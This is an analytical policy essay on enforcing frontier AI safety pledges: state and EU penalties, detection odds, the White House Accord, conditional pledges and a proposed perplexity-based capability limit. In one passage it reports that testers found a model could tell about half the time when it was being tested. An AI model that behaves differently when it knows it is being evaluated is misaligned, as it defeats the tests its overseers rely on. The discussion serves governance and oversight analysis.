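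New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue over missed reports and false statements (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Members of the public can't sue under the act.

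The EU AI Act is much stricter on paper. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers of general-purpose models. The table compares these laws with the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026.

| | How a breach may come to light | Largest penalty | Can the developer rewrite the promise first? |
|---|---|---|---|
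| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, protected whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, a new state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not its legal duty to report |
| EU AI Act | Information requests and model evaluations by EU officials | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not its duties under the act |
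| White House Accord | Internal teams, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Yes |

Under California's 30-day rule, described in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a developer could apparently change its framework, act on the new version immediately and tell the public up to a month later. If customers always heard about a change before the developer acted on it, they could withdraw their trust before the developer took advantage of it. Still, the rule is better than letting developers amend their frameworks quietly. If it had applied in 2024, Anthropic would probably have had to publish a reason for dropping its promise to define the next safety level, provided the change counted as material.

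Developers also decide which promises to put in the enforceable document. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and another "for real". Even a committed developer has reason to promise less where a mistake could lead to a fine, so the boldest pledges are likely to stay out of the enforceable document.

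### How big is a million dollars?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that breaking a pledge let a company of that size release a model a week earlier, and that this added only 1% to the week's revenue. The company would gain about $13 million, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were sure to be fined. The state would have to fine it for at least 13 separate violations to offset the gain.

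Legislators initially proposed larger penalties. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million. New York also cut its maximums, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. New York Law Journal (2025) calls the resulting stakes "modest".

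European fines could deter ordinary breaches. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales, so even a 5% chance of paying it means an expected loss of $100 million. But if a breach raised the value of a $2 trillion company by 10%, a $2 billion fine would be 1% of the gain.

Small fines may still have an effect, because a successful lawsuit also produces evidence. Customers who ignored rumours about a developer might take a court's finding seriously, and their loss of trust could cost the developer far more than $1 million. In that case the law works mainly by improving the information on which reputations depend.

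### The Accord

The White House Accord asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It isn't legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

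In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States also objects to the wording. He points out that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that nobody can prove such a statement false. His former committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The later deadlines for hiring an auditor and setting minimum standards make the Accord easier to verify, since outsiders can check whether the companies meet them. These deadlines raise *d* in the formula, but *F* remains zero, so a company that misses one loses only its reputation.

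### Who will bring the case?

Enforcers also need a reputation for being willing to sue. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a lawsuit against one of the world's richest companies could easily cost more than the $1 million at stake. Like Selten's chain store, the attorney general would then have to fight at a loss to deter later breaches, and developers will wonder whether that is likely. If officials detect half of all breaches and pursue 40% of those they detect, *d* is 20% and the penalty has to be at least 5 in the running game.

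A change in the law could also reduce *d* to zero. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the Californian and New York rules federal and permanently override the states' own. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that a single Commerce Department official would be responsible for enforcement, and that nobody else could act if that official wasn't interested.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn that AI companies might write a weak federal standard to displace stronger state laws. They compare this to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support. The law provided for optional audits, while many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use.

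Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and another transparency bill, Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An opportunistic company might well support rules that penalise it so little. But Amodei has since called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, and he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas. The other version of the objection, that regulation keeps out small competitors, doesn't fit the Californian and New York laws very well, because their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue.

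### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer may refuse to make an enforceable pledge because its rivals haven't made one. Suppose two developers can each stop at some level of capability or go beyond it. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both go on, each gets 1. If only one goes on, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A developer that promises to stop regardless of what its rival does could end up with 0. One that promises to stop only if its rival signs the same pledge gets at least 1, provided the rival keeps the pledge.

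A conditional pledge removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but once both developers have signed, each could still gain 1 by secretly continuing. They therefore still need penalties that satisfy the same condition as before. Signing also reveals little about a developer's type, because an opportunistic one has just as much reason to sign.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits of this kind on 22 November 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric* reports that developers would commit not to exceed an agreed level of capability until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Altman backed the proposal, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety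 Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to it.

The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's figures are logarithms of perplexity, where lower is better, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next piece a typical probability of about 37% and 40%. Pachocki writes that major abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, where that probability would be about 50%. He hasn't proposed a figure for the first limit or a date for it to take effect.

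Developers would find it hard to check one another's perplexity scores. OpenAI measured its score on private company code, and rivals use different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable. A developer could also make its model more capable without changing its score, for example by having it reason step by step. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Publishing the scores does require a small sacrifice from OpenAI, because they show competitors how far it has got.

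Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses certain work, and the others pause related work until they have adequate precautions. A developer therefore doesn't fall behind by reporting a dangerous result. But tests are becoming less reliable. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

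Some existing policies apply by default but can be relaxed if a rival misbehaves. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. False alarms could quickly undermine such pledges. If a developer has four rivals, and each has a 10% chance per generation of appearing to cut corners, the chance that at least one gives it an excuse to relax its pledge is 34% in one generation and 72% over three.

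Competition law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal deal between competitors to restrict output. Current exemptions give only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement before they can safely sign a pledge with penalties.

### Penalties for a developer that has already won

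An agency with the power to block a model would threaten something that grows with the prize. Suppose a blocked developer gets nothing in that generation, while one that keeps its pledge and is trusted gets 2. If breaking the pledge would gain it *G*, the threat works when

*d* ≥ *G* / (2 + *G*)

To deter breaches, the agency needs to catch one in three if the developer would gain 1, and nine in ten if it would gain 18. A fine worth 2 would not by itself outweigh a gain of 18, even if it were certain. The agency would also have to block secret use inside the company, since a developer could use an unreleased model to build the next one.

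RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models a similar problem between states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply with a mutual limit, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of sharing in a catastrophe deters some cheating, but deterring a state from cheating to reach AGI first requires detection. As AGI approaches, less time remains to punish cheating, so even good detection deters less.

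RAND recommends agreeing now on measures that would make a state's position after AGI depend on how it behaved beforehand. A company might similarly lose the right to sell a model it built in breach of a pledge. Whoever enforced this would need to remain powerful enough to take the gains from AGI away from the developer that had built it.
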